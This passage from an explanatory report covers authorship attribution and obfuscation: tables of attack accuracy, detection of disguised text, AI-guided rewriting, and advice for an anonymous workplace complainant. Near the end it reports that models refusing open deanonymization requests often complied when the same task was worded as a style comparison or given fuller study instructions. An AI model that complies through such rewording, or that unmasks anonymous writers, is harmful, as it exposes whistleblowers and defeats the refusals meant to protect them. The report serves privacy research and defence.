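| Newspaper opinion pieces | 76.9 | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Film reviews, 10 authors | 98.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| Film reviews, 62 authors | 95.2 | 31.3 | 43.0 |
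| Enron emails | 89.9 | 34.6 | 38.1 |

The altered posts were more than 95% similar to the originals, and a typical change was from "very charming" to "really charming". A spelling corrector didn't undo the effect. Even so, an accuracy of 31.3% among 62 reviewers is about 19 times what guessing would achieve.

The method also skips stop words, which are mostly function words, to keep the posts readable. Every attacking classifier in the study was related to BERT, so the results don't show that UPTON would stop Delta or a classifier built on function words. UPTON also wouldn't help the company's employees, because their writing samples are on the employer's own server.

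### Detecting and undoing a disguise

An attacker may notice that a text has been disguised. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, used BERT and GPT-2 to calculate how probable each word was in its context. Disguised texts contained fewer probable words than ordinary writing and so read less smoothly. The researchers trained classifiers to use this difference to detect disguised texts, and tested them on texts by other authors.

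One study tested detectors on three automatic disguises. The first simplified the text, for instance by expanding contractions and dropping remarks in parentheses. The second moved features such as sentence length toward the average for the collection. The third, Mutant-X, searched for the word changes most likely to make an attribution program name the wrong author. The best detectors had an average F1 of 0.87. Mutant-X was the hardest to detect. In one test, the detectors missed 72% of its texts on average, compared with 7% of the simplified texts.

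These figures come from tests in which 10–15% of the texts were disguised. On the blogs, the best detector found 71% of the disguised texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. If only one blog post in 100 were disguised, about seven in ten of the posts the detector flagged would not be disguised.

Many of the disguised texts did not hide their authors. Another attribution program still identified who wrote 68 of 127 academic texts and 387 of 571 blog posts.

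An attacker who guesses which tool the writer used can train a classifier on text rewritten by that tool. The company could run its 8,000 staff emails through the tool, and the classifier would learn the habits that survive the rewriting. Shetty and colleagues used a classifier like this while training their network, but their final tests used classifiers trained only on real text. Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker's classifier as altered posts accumulated. Its accuracy on 62 reviewers fell from 95% to 36% because it learned the wrong styles from the altered posts. Neither experiment shows how well a disguised complaint would hold up against a classifier trained on disguised samples from every employee, but it would probably do worse than the results above suggest.

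### Rewriting by a language model

A general language model can now rewrite a whole text fluently in seconds. Zhang and Zhang compared a plain paraphrase with one guided by their attack, SALA, which identifies the features that pointed to the author, such as long sentences or a favorite technical term. They gave the model these findings as instructions for rewriting the article.

| Attack | No rewriting | Plain paraphrase | Guided rewriting |
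|---|---|---|---|
| One targeted journalist (F1) | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Author among the top three names | 15.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in the first test, so guided rewriting removed most of the attack's advantage. But the rewriting targeted the same clues that SALA uses, and SALA is a weak attack. Zhang and Zhang did not test whether an n-gram classifier would still recognize the journalists. They compared embeddings to check whether the meaning had changed and reported that it was largely the same.

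Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against stronger models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content, then averaged the results. The table shows how often two models identified the author, in percent.

| Texts | Opus, original | Opus, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reviews | 41 | 16 | 41 | 15 |
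| Journal reviews | 21 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Reddit comments | 17 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Stories | 20 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Research papers | 35 | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Rewriting helped the confidential reviewers most and writers of stories and papers least, probably because plots and research topics survive a change of wording. Well-known writers gained little. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus rated very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5.2, their strongest model, on the rewritten texts, so the remaining risk is probably greater than the table shows.

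Models can also recognize AI rewriting. In a sample of texts in which people supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Fable labeled the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. This label doesn't identify the writer, but an attacker can infer from it that the style is unreliable evidence of who the writer is and that the content deserves more attention.

AI companies could protect writers by making their models refuse to name authors. Zhang and Zhang found that models usually rejected an open request to deanonymize somebody but often complied with requests to compare an article's style with that of known authors. Wording also affected refusals in tests by Desai and colleagues. Through Claude Code, Fable declined to name the author for 443 of 500 Reddit comments when given a short request, but for only 199 when given the study's full instructions. Through the programming interface,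 it declined for 77 with the short request and 16 with the full instructions.

### Whether similar prose protects anyone

People who let the same few models polish their writing may come to sound alike, and stylometry would fail if everyone wrote identically. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, describe this convergence as a loss of linguistic diversity, and *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) addresses the same trend.

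Polishing that makes people's styles only somewhat more alike may do little to hide who wrote a text. If it halved every difference in how often the 40 employees use each function word, the standard deviations would halve too. Delta divides each difference by the standard deviation, so its ranking would stay the same. Polishing protects a writer only if it reduces the differences between people more than the variation within each person's own writing. Opus named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though several studies describe AI models' prose as increasingly uniform.

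Polishing protects an anonymous writer more if the attacker's samples of their writing are unpolished. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable named the reviewer of 45% of the journal reviews that a detector labeled human, 24% of those labeled mixed and 3.5% of those labeled AI-written. Reviewers who use AI may also be less well known, so AI use may not explain the whole difference.

### Facts that survive the rewriting

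A rewriting program that keeps the meaning of a text also keeps the facts that identify its writer. If a complaint still mentions the writer's eleven years at the company, and only six employees have worked there that long, the writer must be one of those six, however well the program disguises the style. Tests of obfuscation rarely measure whether the remaining facts identify the writer. Wang's survey of defenses assumes that writers have already removed identifying details. When Shetty and colleagues' network changed "wife" to "crush", it hid a fact about the author but also changed the meaning, so the researchers rightly counted the change as an error.

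The writer has to decide which facts the complaint needs. "Several years" might make the same point as "eleven years" without ruling out 34 colleagues as possible authors.

### Measures with evidence behind them

Rewriting by hand takes only time, and it worked for untrained people against older programs. When a language model does the rewriting, the SALA results suggest that naming particular habits to change works better than asking for a paraphrase. Running the model on the writer's own computer avoids sending the draft to a company. A work computer is a poor place for either kind of rewriting.

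Writing less also seems to help. Fable identified the writer for 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, but each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have had better-known writers. It is worth removing references to one's own work, which made journal reviewers far easier to name. Using a new account for a sensitive post separates it from years of earlier remarks, which the experiment with film discussions showed to be dangerous in large numbers.

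Deleting old posts may keep them out of the training data of later models, but it can't remove what a released model has already learned from them.
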